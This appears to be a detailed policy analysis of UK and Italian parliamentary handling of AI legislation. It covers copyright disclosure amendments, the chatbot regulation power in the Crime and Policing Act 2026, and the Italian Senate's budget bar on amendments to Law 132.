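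On the last day, Lord Berkeley of Knighton tabled another amendment, 49U, which would have written a disclosure duty into the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Anyone training an AI model for a service with UK users would have had to publish a list of the copyrighted works used, except those the owner had licensed. The amendment needed no ministerial regulations and named no regulator. The Lords accepted the Commons text on 11 June without it, so the Commons clerks never had to decide whether it engaged privilege. It might have been less likely to do so than 49B or 49D, because copyright owners enforce most of their rights by suing at their own expense.

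### The case for waiting, and Kidron's reply

Ministers said they supported transparency but objected to requiring it through amendment 49B. Bryant argued that Parliament should deal with disclosure, licensing, technical standards and enforcement "in the round" because they affected one another. He said music, images and text would probably need different technical solutions, and that a new enforcement system would normally have its own bill, whereas 49B left ministers to design it by regulation. He also told MPs that 49B would not help artists immediately, since the regulations were months away.

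When MPs debated amendment 49D, Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, said it would give him powers without specifying how he should use them, and that a successor could use them very differently. In the Lords, Jones argued that legislating immediately would treat the 11,500 people who had answered the consultation as irrelevant.

The government also had practical reasons to want the bill finished. The bill contained new offences on intimate deepfakes and powers to preserve data for coroners investigating a child's death. The EU was waiting for settled UK law before renewing the decision that lets personal data flow freely from Europe to the UK. Kidron resented the suggestion that she was putting the bill at risk, and noted that she had campaigned for the coroner provisions herself.

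Kidron's main reply was that the consultation concerned changes to copyright law, while she was asking only for the means to enforce the existing law. She argued that every month of delay favoured the companies already copying, and told the Lords on 4 June that "Inaction is not neutral." She also pointed to a change in Labour's position. In January 2024, when Labour was in opposition and Kidron proposed copyright rules for a different bill, Jones hoped that bill would provide "long-overdue" protection.

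Kidron accused ministers of contradicting themselves, because they had called one version of her amendment too comprehensive and another not comprehensive enough without drafting an alternative. When ministers said this was the wrong bill for the subject, she replied that the Commons clerks had "no problem" with it. She was right about procedure. Bryant told MPs that an amendment on labelling AI-generated images would probably have been out of order, but nobody ruled Kidron's amendments out of scope. In 2026, peers used another broad government bill for amendments on AI chatbots.

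The argument against piecemeal law was strongest against 49B, which set detailed disclosure rules and a 12-month deadline whatever the consultation concluded. Technology companies had told the government they wanted high-level, industry-led commitments, and 49B would have decided the question against them in advance. The argument was weaker against 49D, which waited for the government's report and left the method of enforcement open. A disclosure duty was also compatible with the government's own plan, since ministers' preferred opt-out came with transparency measures. Kyle accepted some of the blame for the confusion, telling MPs on 22 May that he regretted the way the consultation and the bill had "collided", and that stating a preferred option had made it look as if he had taken a side.

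Ministers proposed expert working groups instead, with members from both industries. Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative who chaired the Commons culture committee, doubted that these would achieve much. She told MPs on 10 June that the previous government had set up a similar group and the AI companies had walked away from it. Members seeking change in such a group have little leverage if the other side is content with the present position, so Kidron wanted a deadline in law.

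### What privilege changed

The government used its majority to keep a disclosure duty out of the Act. MPs rejected amendment 49B by 129 votes, 49D by 71 (Beyond the Vote, 2025) and 49F by 132 (Beyond the Vote, *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F*, 2025). The margin was largest for 49F, the only one of the three that did not engage financial privilege, so removing the cost did not make the proposal more acceptable to the government.

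The smaller margin on 22 May was perhaps due more to timing than to the amendment, because the vote fell on a Thursday just before a recess and 328 MPs did not take part. Some Labour MPs were uneasy, though. A peer who watched that day's debate counted 13 interventions during Kyle's speech, nine of them from Labour MPs, all expressing some concern. If the Commons had ruled the amendments out of order, those MPs could not have pressed Kyle in a debate on them, and he might not have apologised for the consultation.

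Privilege had more influence on the wording, although its effect is hard to separate from that of the policy objections. The move from compulsory enforcement in 49B to optional enforcement in 49D looks like an attempt to avoid a charge, and supporters defended it in those terms. The later deadline in 49D addressed the complaint that Parliament should wait for the evidence. The switch to a draft bill in 49F addressed both kinds of objection. It cost nothing, and it took up Bryant's argument that a new enforcement system needed its own bill and Kyle's wish for comprehensive legislation rather than open-ended powers for ministers. In meeting both sets of objections, Kidron gave up most of the original duty.

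Timing is the strongest reason to think that privilege affected the result. Support in the Lords was highest in May, when 289 peers voted for 49D, but convention then prevented the House from insisting on an enforceable version. By 4 June, when it was free to insist, support had dropped to 221, the Conservative front bench had said it would not prolong the dispute, and the text at stake was only a draft bill. Had the Lords been able to insist on 49B or 49D in May, ministers would have had to choose between making a real concession and losing the bill. They might still have offered only a faster report, because many peers were uncomfortable about defying the elected House on any subject, and Kidron herself said she believed in the primacy of the Commons.

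Some of the criticism of privilege during the dispute was unfair. Wishart said that he had never seen the Commons invoke it in almost 25 years as an MP, and suspected it was a device to stop the Lords sending the amendment back. But the clerks' figures show that the Commons rejected 43 amendments that engaged privilege between 2009 and 2012 alone, and the decision about 49B was not the government's to make. He had better grounds for his suspicion about the effect of privilege, because the Lords could not send back the same text. Lord Brennan of Canton, a Labour peer, made a more careful complaint. He accepted that the Commons had the right to rely on privilege but thought the government should also make its case. Ministers did so in both chambers, but the formal reply to 49B and 49D gave no policy argument that the Lords could address in a new amendment, so Kidron had to work out from speeches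 what the government might accept.

### What the Act required and what followed

The bill became law on 19 June 2025. Section 135 of the Act requires an economic assessment of the consultation's four options, including their effects on copyright owners, AI developers and small businesses. Section 136 requires a report on the use of copyright works in AI development, covering transparency, technical standards, licensing and enforcement. Section 137 requires the progress statement.

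The UK government published its *Copyright and artificial intelligence progress report* (2025) on 15 December, three days before the deadline, and the other two documents on 18 March 2026, the last day the Act allowed.

In the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers dropped the opt-out as their preferred policy, without replacing it, after most respondents had rejected it. They said they would not reform copyright law until they were confident that a change would meet their economic aims, citing the lack of consensus and of good evidence. On disclosure, ministers accepted that knowing how developers train their models can help copyright owners assert their rights, but they proposed only to monitor how other countries' rules work and to develop best practice with industry, which might inform later legislation. They would consider a regulator's role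 if they decided to legislate. The Lords had won the inclusion of enforcement in the report, but it commits the government to no new enforcement measure.

The economic assessment is similarly cautious. It puts no monetary value on the costs or benefits of any option and names no preferred one. According to the assessment, officials knew of no training of the most advanced general-purpose models in UK data centres. Much of that training happens in countries such as the United States, where developers argue that the law allows them to use copyrighted works without a licence. Kidron's duty would still have applied to those models because it depended on where the users were. But an artist who found their painting on a developer's list might have had to sue abroad, under less favourable law. Disclosure would have given owners evidence, and perhaps a stronger position in licensing talks, but it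 would not have guaranteed that they could win in a British court.

Lord Liddle, a Labour peer who supported the government, told the Lords on 2 June that Kidron had already won, because no government could now ignore the creative industries. Kidron answered that winning would mean seeing one of her amendments in the Act. Both were partly right. The government no longer prefers the opt-out that she and her allies fought, although the consultation responses alone might have changed its position. There is still no disclosure duty. Amendment 49B would have required ministers to lay draft regulations by June 2026. Given the date of the government's report, 49F would have required a draft bill by the same month, and 49D draft regulations by September.

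People outside Parliament have continued to call for a disclosure duty. Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which gained more than 10,000 signatures on Parliament's website, asked the government to make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on. The government replied on 27 August 2026 that it would look at best practice on transparency as part of a review, announced in March, of creators' control over their work.

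That review had still not appeared on 13 October, when Dinenage wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she first asked which minister and department were now responsible for AI and copyright, because a government reorganisation had left this unclear. She also asked when the government would publish the review, and about a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content and a consultation on digital copies of people's voices and faces, which ministers had planned for the summer.

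## United Kingdom: AI chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026

Baroness Kidron's next AI amendments concerned chatbots. In March 2026 the Lords added six of them to the Crime and Policing Bill, a large government bill on subjects from fly-tipping to terrorism. They would have made it an offence to supply a chatbot that produces illegal content or harms children in specified ways. The Lords also accepted a government amendment that let ministers extend the Online Safety Act 2023 to more chatbots by regulation. Only the government's amendment became law. By December 2026 ministers had begun consulting on how to use the power but had made no regulations.

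### The gap in the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act, enforced by the communications regulator Ofcom, requires certain internet services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. Parliament wrote the Act around types of service, and chatbots are not one of them. According to *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026), the law firm RPC's summary of Ofcom's guidance, the Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users share content with each other, searches the internet or publishes pornographic material. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that the Act also covers AI-generated content that someone posts on a social network, just as it would cover a human's post.

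The Act does not cover a chatbot that answers only from its own model and gives users no way to share the answers on the service. Two chatbots that pose similar risks can therefore have different legal duties. In 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images created by Grok, its built-in chatbot. Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way, according to *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), an announcement by DCMS, the department responsible for online safety.

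In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, was still asking lawmakers to identify gaps in the Online Safety Act (Hersey, 2025, *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act's gaps*). By 2 March 2026 ministers had accepted that there was one. Hanson and Levitt (2026) told the opposition in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that work with Ofcom had shown an "uneven application" of the Act to generative AI. Ministers and Kidron then disagreed about how to close the gap and whether the law should also deal with chatbots that harm children without producing anything illegal. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that eight in ten children in the UK now use chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults.

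### Two ways to close it

UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Marshalled List of Motions and Amendments* includes Kidron's amendments, numbered 360 and 368 to 372. The main one, Amendment 368, created three offences: supplying a chatbot that produced listed kinds of content, failing to assess its risks properly, and failing to reduce them. The list covered illegal content for all users. For under-18s it also covered content that the Online Safety Act treats as harmful to children, chatbots likely to mislead a child into thinking they were human, and designs that coercively kept a child talking.

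The amendment would have required the risk assessment to include red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. For companion chatbots, which simulate a relationship, the assessment would also have had to consider addictive design, emotional manipulation and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Providers would have had to refer questions about suicide to the Samaritans or a similar service, use reliable age checks where a chatbot could produce the most harmful material, and publish a yearly report on their compliance.

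The other five amendments extended these rules or dealt with their enforcement. Amendment 360 created similar offences for content that promoted terrorism or violence or threatened national security. Amendment 370 made directors and managers liable if they consented to an offence or connived in it, and amendment 371 gave a defence to providers who had taken reasonable steps and let users report problems. Amendment 369 would have let Ofcom ask a court for measures to disrupt the business of some offenders, and amendment 372 would have let anyone facing serious harm from a chatbot ask a court to make the provider act. The maximum penalty for the offences was five years in prison.

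The government's amendment 367 is now section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It lets the Secretary of State amend any provision of the Online Safety Act except the section that defines harm. The changes must aim to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI to commit "priority offences", the crimes to which that Act gives most weight. Regulations may, for example, give AI providers the same duties as search engines and let Ofcom fine them. Section 248 places no duty on any provider, and ministers do not have to use the power. The Commons rejected Kidron's amendments and offered amendment 372A instead, which requires the Secretary of State to report on progress by 31 December 2026 unless draft regulations have already reached Parliament.

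| | Kidron's amendments | Government amendments 367 and 372A |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Companies and individuals that create or supply chatbots | The Secretary of State, who must report to Parliament |
| Content | Illegal content, material promoting terrorism or violence, and content or design that harms under-18s | Illegal content and the use of AI for priority offences |
| Services | AI systems that converse like a human | Any internet service that can generate AI content, if regulations cover it |
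| Enforcement | Prosecution, with court measures sought by Ofcom in some cases | None until ministers make regulations, which may let Ofcom investigate and fine |
| Help for users | A right to ask a court to order the provider to act | Regulations may require a complaints procedure |
| Overseas providers | No specific provision | Regulations may cover services with UK links |

### The objections to Kidron's text

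Ministers argued that regulation suited the problem better than criminal law. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister in the Lords, said the offences would leave companies unsure what counted as compliance, would duplicate the Online Safety Act and would not apply overseas, where some of the greatest risks arise. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, told MPs that Kidron's amendments would miss image generators and AI toys, according to Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

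The text supports some of this. The amendments had no clause on conduct abroad. Amendment 369 applied only to offences connected with a service that the Online Safety Act already regulated, so Ofcom could not have used it against a company whose only product was a standalone chatbot. Police and prosecutors would have had to deal with those companies, many of them foreign. The definition would probably have excluded an image generator that did not converse, but a talking toy seems to fit it.

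The drafting also contained a serious error. One paragraph on companion chatbots required the provider to ensure that the chatbot *had* language suggesting that the user's relationship with it should exclude others. Kidron's supporters presumably meant the opposite. As written, the paragraph could have made it illegal for a provider to leave such language out. A drafting office would probably have caught the error.

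But bad drafting does not explain why ministers replaced the duties with a power. Another Lords amendment to the same bill gave penalty points to convicted fly-tippers but, Hanson said, amended the wrong Act. The government agreed with the aim, so it moved the provision to the right Act and raised the penalty from three points to between three and nine. It could have fixed the chatbot amendment in the same way, for example by putting a duty to assess risks into the Online Safety Act itself.

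The government also replaced rules with powers elsewhere in the bill. Peers had voted to let courts close premises linked to crime for up to 12 months instead of three. The Commons substitute let ministers change the maximum by regulation after consulting. Viscount Goschen, a Conservative who spoke for the amendment, welcomed this because Hanson promised that the consultation would cover how to use the power, not whether to use it. In response to another amendment, which banned private companies from profiting when they issued fixed penalty notices, the government offered only guidance that "may" address the subject, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked for "may" to be changed to "must".

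### One sitting for 532 amendments

The bill came back to the Commons on 14 April 2026 with 532 Lords amendments. According to the House of Commons Library (2026), the government had opposed 27 of them in the Lords and proposed most of the others. Ministers also controlled the time for debate. Before the debate, the House agreed without discussion to a timetable, moved by Jones, requiring MPs to finish all 532 by 7pm (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Commons meets at 11.30am on Tuesdays, so even a debate lasting the whole day would have allowed less than a minute for each amendment. If the Lords sent the bill back, MPs would have three hours for the first round and one hour for each round after that.

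Many of the 532 amendments were minor or uncontroversial, and MPs did not need to discuss them separately. But the government had also added new policies in the Lords. One amendment required the police to consider the cumulative disruption from repeated protests when setting conditions on a march. An MP asked why the Commons had no chance to debate and vote on it. When others complained too, Jones replied that MPs were debating it that day and had several hours to do so.

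During Jones's speech, one MP asked twice why the government would not require companies to design chatbots safely from the start, and compared its approach to waiting for an aircraft to crash before thinking about safety features. A member of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee welcomed the government's power but asked for action before the end of the year. Jones said she would work with the technology department to act as quickly as possible.

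MPs approved the chatbot power, Amendment 367, in a single vote with all the remaining Lords amendments, by 247 to 21, according to Beyond the Vote's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). Another 380 MPs did not take part.

### Financial privilege for the government's own amendment

At the start of the debate, the chair announced that nine Lords amendments engaged financial privilege: 12, 256, 260, 264, 335, 361, 366, 367 and 369. These included the government's chatbot power and Kidron's clause on Ofcom. The chair gave no reasons, but either provision could have created extra work for the regulator.

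The Commons waived its privilege for four of the nine amendments. MPs accepted 335, 366 and 367 unchanged, and accepted 361, which pardons women convicted of ending their own pregnancies, with changes to make it workable. They replaced 256, 260, 264 and 369 with government text and rejected only amendment 12 outright.

Amendment 12 would have required local waste authorities in England to collect all fly-tipped waste, including waste on private land, and try to recover the cost from the offender. The Commons rejected it for the standard reason that it "would involve a charge on public funds". When the Lords considered this on 16 April, Hanson said the amendment would place a substantial unfunded burden on councils. Goschen, who had proposed it, called financial privilege "an unarguable point" and conceded, according to Parallel Parliament's *Commons Reasons and Amendments*.

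Cost was a real objection to amendment 12. Councils and other bodies recorded 1.26 million fly-tipping incidents in 2024–25, and Goschen himself mentioned a recent case in which clearing 200 tonnes cost £40,000. The chatbot power will probably cost much less, and regulations may let Ofcom recover its costs through fees on AI companies. But the chair's list did not distinguish between large and small sums. It only identified the amendments that MPs could refuse on financial grounds. MPs used that right to refuse amendment 12, which the government opposed, and waived it for amendment 367, which the government had written.

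Because the Commons offered a substitute for Kidron's six amendments, it did not have to give a reason for rejecting them. The Lords could therefore consider insisting on all six, including amendment 369, and financial privilege did not protect the government from another vote on chatbots. Kidron was in a stronger procedural position than in May 2025, when the Commons rejected her copyright amendments on grounds of cost alone.

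### The last vote in the Lords

Hanson and Narayan did not meet Kidron until the evening of 15 April, after they had tabled the amendment requiring a report. The next day Kidron asked the Lords to insist on her amendments. She told them about a 16-year-old who had asked ChatGPT about methods of suicide hours before his death, and said the government had met her concerns with "process, not action". Hanson replied that both sides wanted to protect children and differed only on how to do it most effectively.

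The debate lasted 13 minutes. Kidron's supporters had decided not to speak so that the House could vote sooner, and she shortened her own speech. She lost the vote by 121 to 115 (UK Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026).

Attendance probably decided the result. At 3.43pm, 123 Conservative peers had helped to defeat the government over a review of organisations linked to Iran. At 4.07pm, only 45 voted with Kidron. Labour's vote fell much less, from 130 to 117. The debate does not show why so many Conservatives were missing. They may have left for the day or thought the government's power was enough. Seven more votes for Kidron would have sent the amendments back to the Commons, where the government had a large majority and debate was limited to three hours.

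The bill became law on 29 April.

### How Parliament scrutinises regulations

A minister usually makes regulations through a statutory instrument, a legal document issued under a power in an Act. The Act sets out Parliament's role. Under the negative procedure, the regulations stand unless either House votes against them, normally within 40 days. Under the draft affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve a draft before the minister can make the regulations.

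A joint committee of both Houses checks whether a statutory instrument is properly drafted and within the minister's powers, and a Lords committee reports on those that raise important policy questions. In the Commons, a small committee usually debates a draft instrument for up to 90 minutes, and the House then votes without further debate.

Neither House can normally amend the text of the regulations. Suppose the chatbot regulations cover illegal content but require nothing of companion chatbots designed to make children dependent on them. An MP who wanted to add such a requirement could not table an amendment. MPs could only approve the regulations as they stood or reject them, which would leave illegal content uncovered too. Rejections are very rare. The Lords have unusual formal power here, because the Commons can eventually override their rejection of most bills but not of regulations.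 They seldom use it, partly because they are unelected.

The chatbot power uses the draft affirmative procedure, the stricter of the two procedures. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) justifies this partly by the power's "Henry VIII nature", meaning that it lets ministers change an Act of Parliament by regulation. Italy's AI law uses a comparable device, the delegated decree.

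### Can a power keep up with technology?

The government argued mainly that it needed to act quickly. The memorandum says chatbots are changing fast and work differently from the search engines and social networks for which Parliament designed the Online Safety Act. Ministers did not yet have evidence about which duties would work, so they could not put detailed rules in the bill. A power would let them consult first and then act without "waiting for another suitable bill". They also said the power had clear limits, because it covered only illegal content and crime, and mostly allowed duties like those already in the Online Safety Act.

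This is a reasonable argument in a country with no AI bill. If Parliament had fixed a definition of "AI chatbot" in 2026, changing it would have required another Act. Kidron's definition depended on imitating human conversation, so it might have missed some AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. The government's December 2026 consultation covers agents as well as image, video and audio generators.

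Clement-Jones called the power "sweeping" and "open-ended", and complained that it did not cover designs that were harmful but legal. Both criticisms can be true because ministers can amend almost any part of the Online Safety Act, but only to deal with illegal content and priority offences. They could use the power to make a chatbot provider tackle content that encourages suicide, which is illegal, but probably not to stop a companion chatbot from making a lonely child dependent on it. A critic quoted in Tech Policy Press's *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* also objected to the use of such wide-ranging powers.

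Kidron also said that the regulations would not extend to enforcement or redress. The Act does allow regulations to give Ofcom its usual enforcement powers and to require complaints procedures, but both are optional. The wording of the power does not include a right for parents to go to court, which amendment 372 would have given them.

Hanson made one concession on scrutiny, promising to show draft regulations to the relevant committees of both Houses, opposition spokespeople and Kidron before formally presenting them to Parliament. Members cannot amend the regulations after that, so this may be their best opportunity to change the text. But the promise is not in the Act, and ministers do not have to accept any comments.

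The government also resisted a detailed Lords proposal to keep under-16s off certain online services, and offered a broad power instead (DLA Piper, 2026). That power became part of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on the same day as the Crime and Policing Act. After further negotiation, ministers had to accept a timetable for using it. Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act* explains that they must present the first regulations within 12 months of a progress statement, or explain the delay and present them six months later. The chatbot power, by contrast, has a deadline for the report but none for regulations.

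### Since Royal Assent

In July 2026 the government announced plans for social media curfews. It also said it was considering mandatory breaks for under-18s who use chatbots and limits on chatbots that give mental health advice. Lewis Silkin's *UK government announces social media curfews and anti-addiction controls* (2026) reported that ministers expected to put the first regulations in the package before Parliament by the end of the year. The two chatbot measures would address some of the legal but harmful behaviour that Kidron's amendments covered, but ministers had not committed to either.

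The consultation on the Crime and Policing Act power opened on 8 December 2026, more than seven months after the Act passed. It asks which AI services the Online Safety Act should cover and what their providers should have to do. Under the proposals, providers would have to assess how likely their chatbot or other AI tool is to generate illegal material, and then reduce that likelihood. Ofcom could fine companies that failed to do so up to £18 million or a tenth of their qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. On the same day, the government launched a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, a subject Caroline Dinenage had asked about in October.

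The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and ministers intend to present regulations to Parliament later that year. That will be too late to avoid the progress report due by 31 December 2026. Kidron had told the Lords in April that Ofcom would get its new duties in 2027 at the earliest.

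## Italy: the budget bar in the AI law of 2025

In September 2025 the Italian parliament passed Law 132, a general AI law that Giorgia Meloni's government had introduced in the Senate on 20 May 2024. The law sets principles for the use of AI in health care, work, the courts and public administration, names two government agencies as the national AI authorities, and leaves much of the detail to government decrees.

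Italian senators, unlike British MPs, can propose public spending without a minister's consent, but a budget rule kept 61 amendments from a vote in committee in March 2025 and another 31 in July. The rule applied in its strictest form because the bill was officially linked to the government's budget plans.

### Article 81 and the Budget Committee

Under Article 81 of the constitution, any law that creates new or greater costs must provide the means to pay for them. A senator may propose an AI inspectorate if the amendment also includes a source of funding, such as a cut to an existing fund. This rule is looser than France's Article 40, which bars members' proposals for new spending even when they offer savings elsewhere.

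The Senate's Budget Committee decides whether an amendment meets the test. A "non-obstructing" opinion clears it. With a simple adverse opinion, the committee advises against the amendment but does not block it. An adverse opinion under Article 81 means the committee sees no valid funding for it. The committee can also clear an amendment on condition that the sponsor removes the part that costs money.

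In the British House of Commons, an official makes this kind of decision. The Italian Senate's Budget Committee consists of senators, mostly from the governing parties, and relies on ministries for much of its information about costs. Its published opinions on the AI amendments identify them only by number and give no reasons.

On an ordinary bill, the full chamber votes on an amendment opposed under Article 81 only if ten senators ask for a vote, under Rule 102-bis in Senato della Repubblica's *Regolamento del Senato* (2022). The Democratic Party and the Five Star Movement, the two largest opposition parties, each have more than ten senators, so either could have forced a vote on its own. The Senate does not allow secret ballots on amendments that raise spending, and ten senators can also request a recorded vote. The government would probably have won, but its senators would have had to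 vote against each proposal in public.

Rule 126-bis removes this option for bills linked to the budget. Paragraph 2-ter makes an amendment inadmissible if it breaks the funding rules or falls outside the bill's subject. Another paragraph lets senators reintroduce in the full chamber only amendments that the committee rejected. A committee cannot reject an amendment without voting on it, so one that the chair rules inadmissible normally cannot be reintroduced. The Senate's President can admit new amendments, but only if they relate to changes that the committee has proposed or the chamber has already made.

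The rule applies to ministers' amendments too, although ministers have the advantage of supplying the costings.

### Why an AI bill was linked to the budget

A bill becomes budget-linked when the government lists it in its annual economic and finance document and parliament approves that document. In the autumn, Senate committees set other work aside to deal with the budget, and bills that affect spending cannot go on the agenda. Budget-linked bills are exempt from both restrictions.

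The AI bill gained little from the exemption, because the committees suspended work on it from 27 November 2024 to 11 March 2025. It was also an odd bill to link to the budget, since it was supposed to cost almost nothing. The budget-linked status had the effect of blocking amendments, though there is no evidence that ministers chose it for that purpose.

Senators are unlikely to succeed in challenging such rulings in court. Nomos' *Ordinanza n. 186 del 2021* (2022) describes a case in which a senator complained to the Constitutional Court that the Budget Committee and the Senate's President had barred amendments without reasons or justification. The Court held the complaint inadmissible.

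### The amendments barred in March 2025

Two Senate committees examined the AI bill jointly. On 11 March their chair, Francesco Zaffini, announced that 44 amendments were inadmissible because the Budget Committee had opposed them under Article 81. The next day he announced another 21 inadmissible amendments in a sitting that lasted ten minutes (Senato della Repubblica, 2025).

Four of the 21 were new versions of amendments already on one of the lists, so the two announcements removed 61 different proposals, one of them only in part. On 18 March the Budget Committee opposed six more texts under Article 81. Four of these were new proposals, which brought the total to 65.

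The numbering in the minutes shows that senators had tabled at least 400 amendments, so the 61 made up about 15 per cent at most. They were concentrated in a few places:

| Article of the bill | Tabled | Barred on 11 and 12 March |
|---|---|---|
| 17, on the national AI strategy | 31 | 23 |
| 5, on economic development | 31 | 8 |
| 13, on public administration, including proposed new articles | 14 | 7 |
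| 10, on AI at work | 35 | 1 |

The pattern depends on the subject of the amendments, because those to a national strategy tend to create committees, funds and programmes, while those on AI at work tend to impose duties on employers.

The amendments on work avoided the budget rule, but the two rapporteurs, the senators who steer a bill through committee, opposed 32 of the 35 and asked the sponsors to withdraw two others. Both rapporteurs came from governing parties, and the government agreed with them each time.

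The March minutes include sponsors' names for only a few barred amendments, so a full count by party is not possible. Democratic senators sponsored three of these. The Budget Committee also opposed two versions of an amendment on AI for people with disabilities from the League, which belongs to the governing coalition. The second version would have promoted incentives and an ethical quality certificate for companies investing in such systems.

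### What the barred amendments would have done

These six examples come from both rounds of amendments, in March and July:

| Proposal | What it would have done | Cost stated in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Technology transfer fund, March | Paid for AI research projects and helped businesses use the results | €500 million over 2025–27 |
| Data centres, Article 5, March | Made it a public aim to encourage investment in data centres and networks | None |
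| Local authorities, Article 17, March | Added support for councils' AI projects to the aims of the national strategy | None |
| State and regions committee, Article 17, March | Shared good practice and monitored the effects of AI policy in each area | None, using existing resources |
| Tax incentives, Article 5, July | Promoted tax relief for investment in AI | €1 million a year for 2025–27 |
| Observatory on AI at work, Article 12, July | Gave an unfunded monitoring body its own budget | Up to €2 million a year |

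The rule worked as intended with the proposed technology transfer fund. The version barred on 12 March relied on savings that the government would have to find by the end of June or, if those fell short, on cuts to environmentally harmful subsidies. The sponsor then reduced the fund from €500 million to €50 million, to be financed from an existing fund. The Budget Committee still advised against it, but no longer under Article 81, so the amendment remained admissible. The rapporteurs and the government opposed it on policy grounds, and the law contains no such fund.

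The Budget Committee opposed the second version of an amendment to create a committee of the state, the regions and local government, even though the text already said that the new committee would create no new costs and would use existing staff and money. The sponsors, all Democrats, then added a sentence saying that members would receive no pay, attendance fees or expenses. The Budget Committee cleared the amendment a week later. An amendment to create a working group with industry went through the same steps.

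The extra sentence had a purpose, since free membership saves money. A drafting office would have known to include it from the start, but senators learned that it was needed only through successive opinions that gave no reasons, in the last weeks of the committee stage.

The Budget Committee sometimes opposed amendments even when they ruled out new costs. Democratic senators proposed a pilot scheme for the use of health data, lasting up to 24 months with a possible 12-month extension. Their second version set out what the admission rules had to cover, required the data protection authority to report on the scheme every year, and created an unpaid committee to choose the scheme's aims. It also ruled out new costs, but the Budget Committee opposed it.

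The third version dropped all of this and required the health ministry to regulate the use of personal data in AI research by decree within 120 days, after consulting the data protection authority and others. The Budget Committee cleared it, and it is now Article 9 of the law in almost the same words. The opposition got an article into the law, but the article delegates power to the ministry instead of setting out the rules the opposition had written.

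### The second round, in July 2025

The Senate passed the bill on 20 March. The Chamber of Deputies amended it on 25 June, so it went back to the Senate, where senators tabled 64 amendments in committee, all from outside the governing parties. The chair ruled 55 inadmissible, and the committees voted down the other nine. Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) gives the text, sponsors and result of each amendment.

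In its opinion of 22 July, the Budget Committee opposed 31 of the 64 amendments (48 per cent) under Article 81 of the Constitution (Senato della Repubblica, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025).

| Group of the first-named sponsor | Tabled | Opposed under Article 81 | Barred for other reasons | Voted down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Star Movement | 26 | 16 | 10 | 0 |
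| Democratic Party | 21 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Greens and Left Alliance | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Autonomies group | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 64 | 31 | 24 | 9 |

The 31 amendments included seven of the 13 on the national strategy (now Article 19), seven of the ten on the observatory (now Article 12), three of the seven on Article 5, and all four on the national AI authorities.

The other 24 probably failed because the bill had returned from the Chamber, and at that stage senators can debate only the Chamber's changes and amendments directly connected with them. This rule applies to all bills and stops the two chambers from reopening the whole text every time. It may explain why the chair barred proposals to ban live facial recognition in public places and to require labels on AI-generated content, neither of which the Budget Committee had opposed. Some of the 31 might have failed for the same reason.

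Most of the nine amendments that reached a vote were minor. Four would only have added a minister to a coordinating committee. The most substantial would have banned the use of data covered by Article 16 to develop facial recognition and similar systems for public places. Another, which drew no objection on cost, would have required an annual report on AI and an annual government bill.

Some of the Budget Committee's decisions in July are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. The Democrats again proposed a committee of the state and the regions, with the same assurances on cost and pay that had satisfied the Budget Committee in March. This time the Budget Committee opposed the proposal under Article 81.

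Something similar happened to a rule on servers. In March the committees had added a requirement that most AI systems for public use run on servers in Italy, but the Chamber removed it. In July the Democrats proposed a narrower version, limited to systems handling strategic data, and the Budget Committee opposed it. That opinion is understandable, since moving systems to Italian servers could well cost public bodies money, but the broader rule would presumably have cost more, and it had passed in March.

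The proposals for the tax incentives and the observatory's budget both included a cost and an existing fund to cover it. The Budget Committee may have doubted that €1 million a year would cover the tax relief, since the cost would depend on how many companies claimed it. That objection does not apply to the observatory, whose budget was capped at €2 million a year. The fund may have had too little money left, but the committee did not say so in its opinion.

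Amendments on the right to an explanation raised the same issue about public bodies' resources. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions made with the help of high-risk AI. Each of the four groups proposed that Italy's data protection authority guarantee this right, set the procedure and be able to demand information from public bodies. The Budget Committee opposed all four amendments.

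None of them included a commitment to use existing resources, and handling such requests would certainly take staff time. Yet the committee had accepted that two other public bodies, the Agency for Digital Italy and the National Cybersecurity Agency, could take on the much larger task of supervising AI under the bill without extra money. In July 2024 the government said they could manage with their existing staff and equipment. It also said that the Agency for Digital Italy's reserves, which had looked like a surplus, were fully committed in its 2024–26 budget. The Budget Committee raised no objection, according to Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

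The bar in July probably made little difference to the final law. Any change would have sent the bill back to the Chamber, so the government had a strong reason to refuse all amendments, and its majority voted down every admissible one. But the opposition lost the chance to make the majority vote on four proposals for the same right.

The bar mattered more in March, because the government's side was still accepting changes to the text. At least one barred proposal became law after its sponsors rewrote it.

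### What passed

Most of the important changes in March came from the rapporteurs. They tabled 13 amendments on 11 March and four more the next day, and the Budget Committee cleared them all. The amendments rewrote the article on the courts, gave the financial regulators a role in supervising AI, and added to the instructions for the government's decrees, including one to let the AI supervisor demand information from developers and inspect them without notice.

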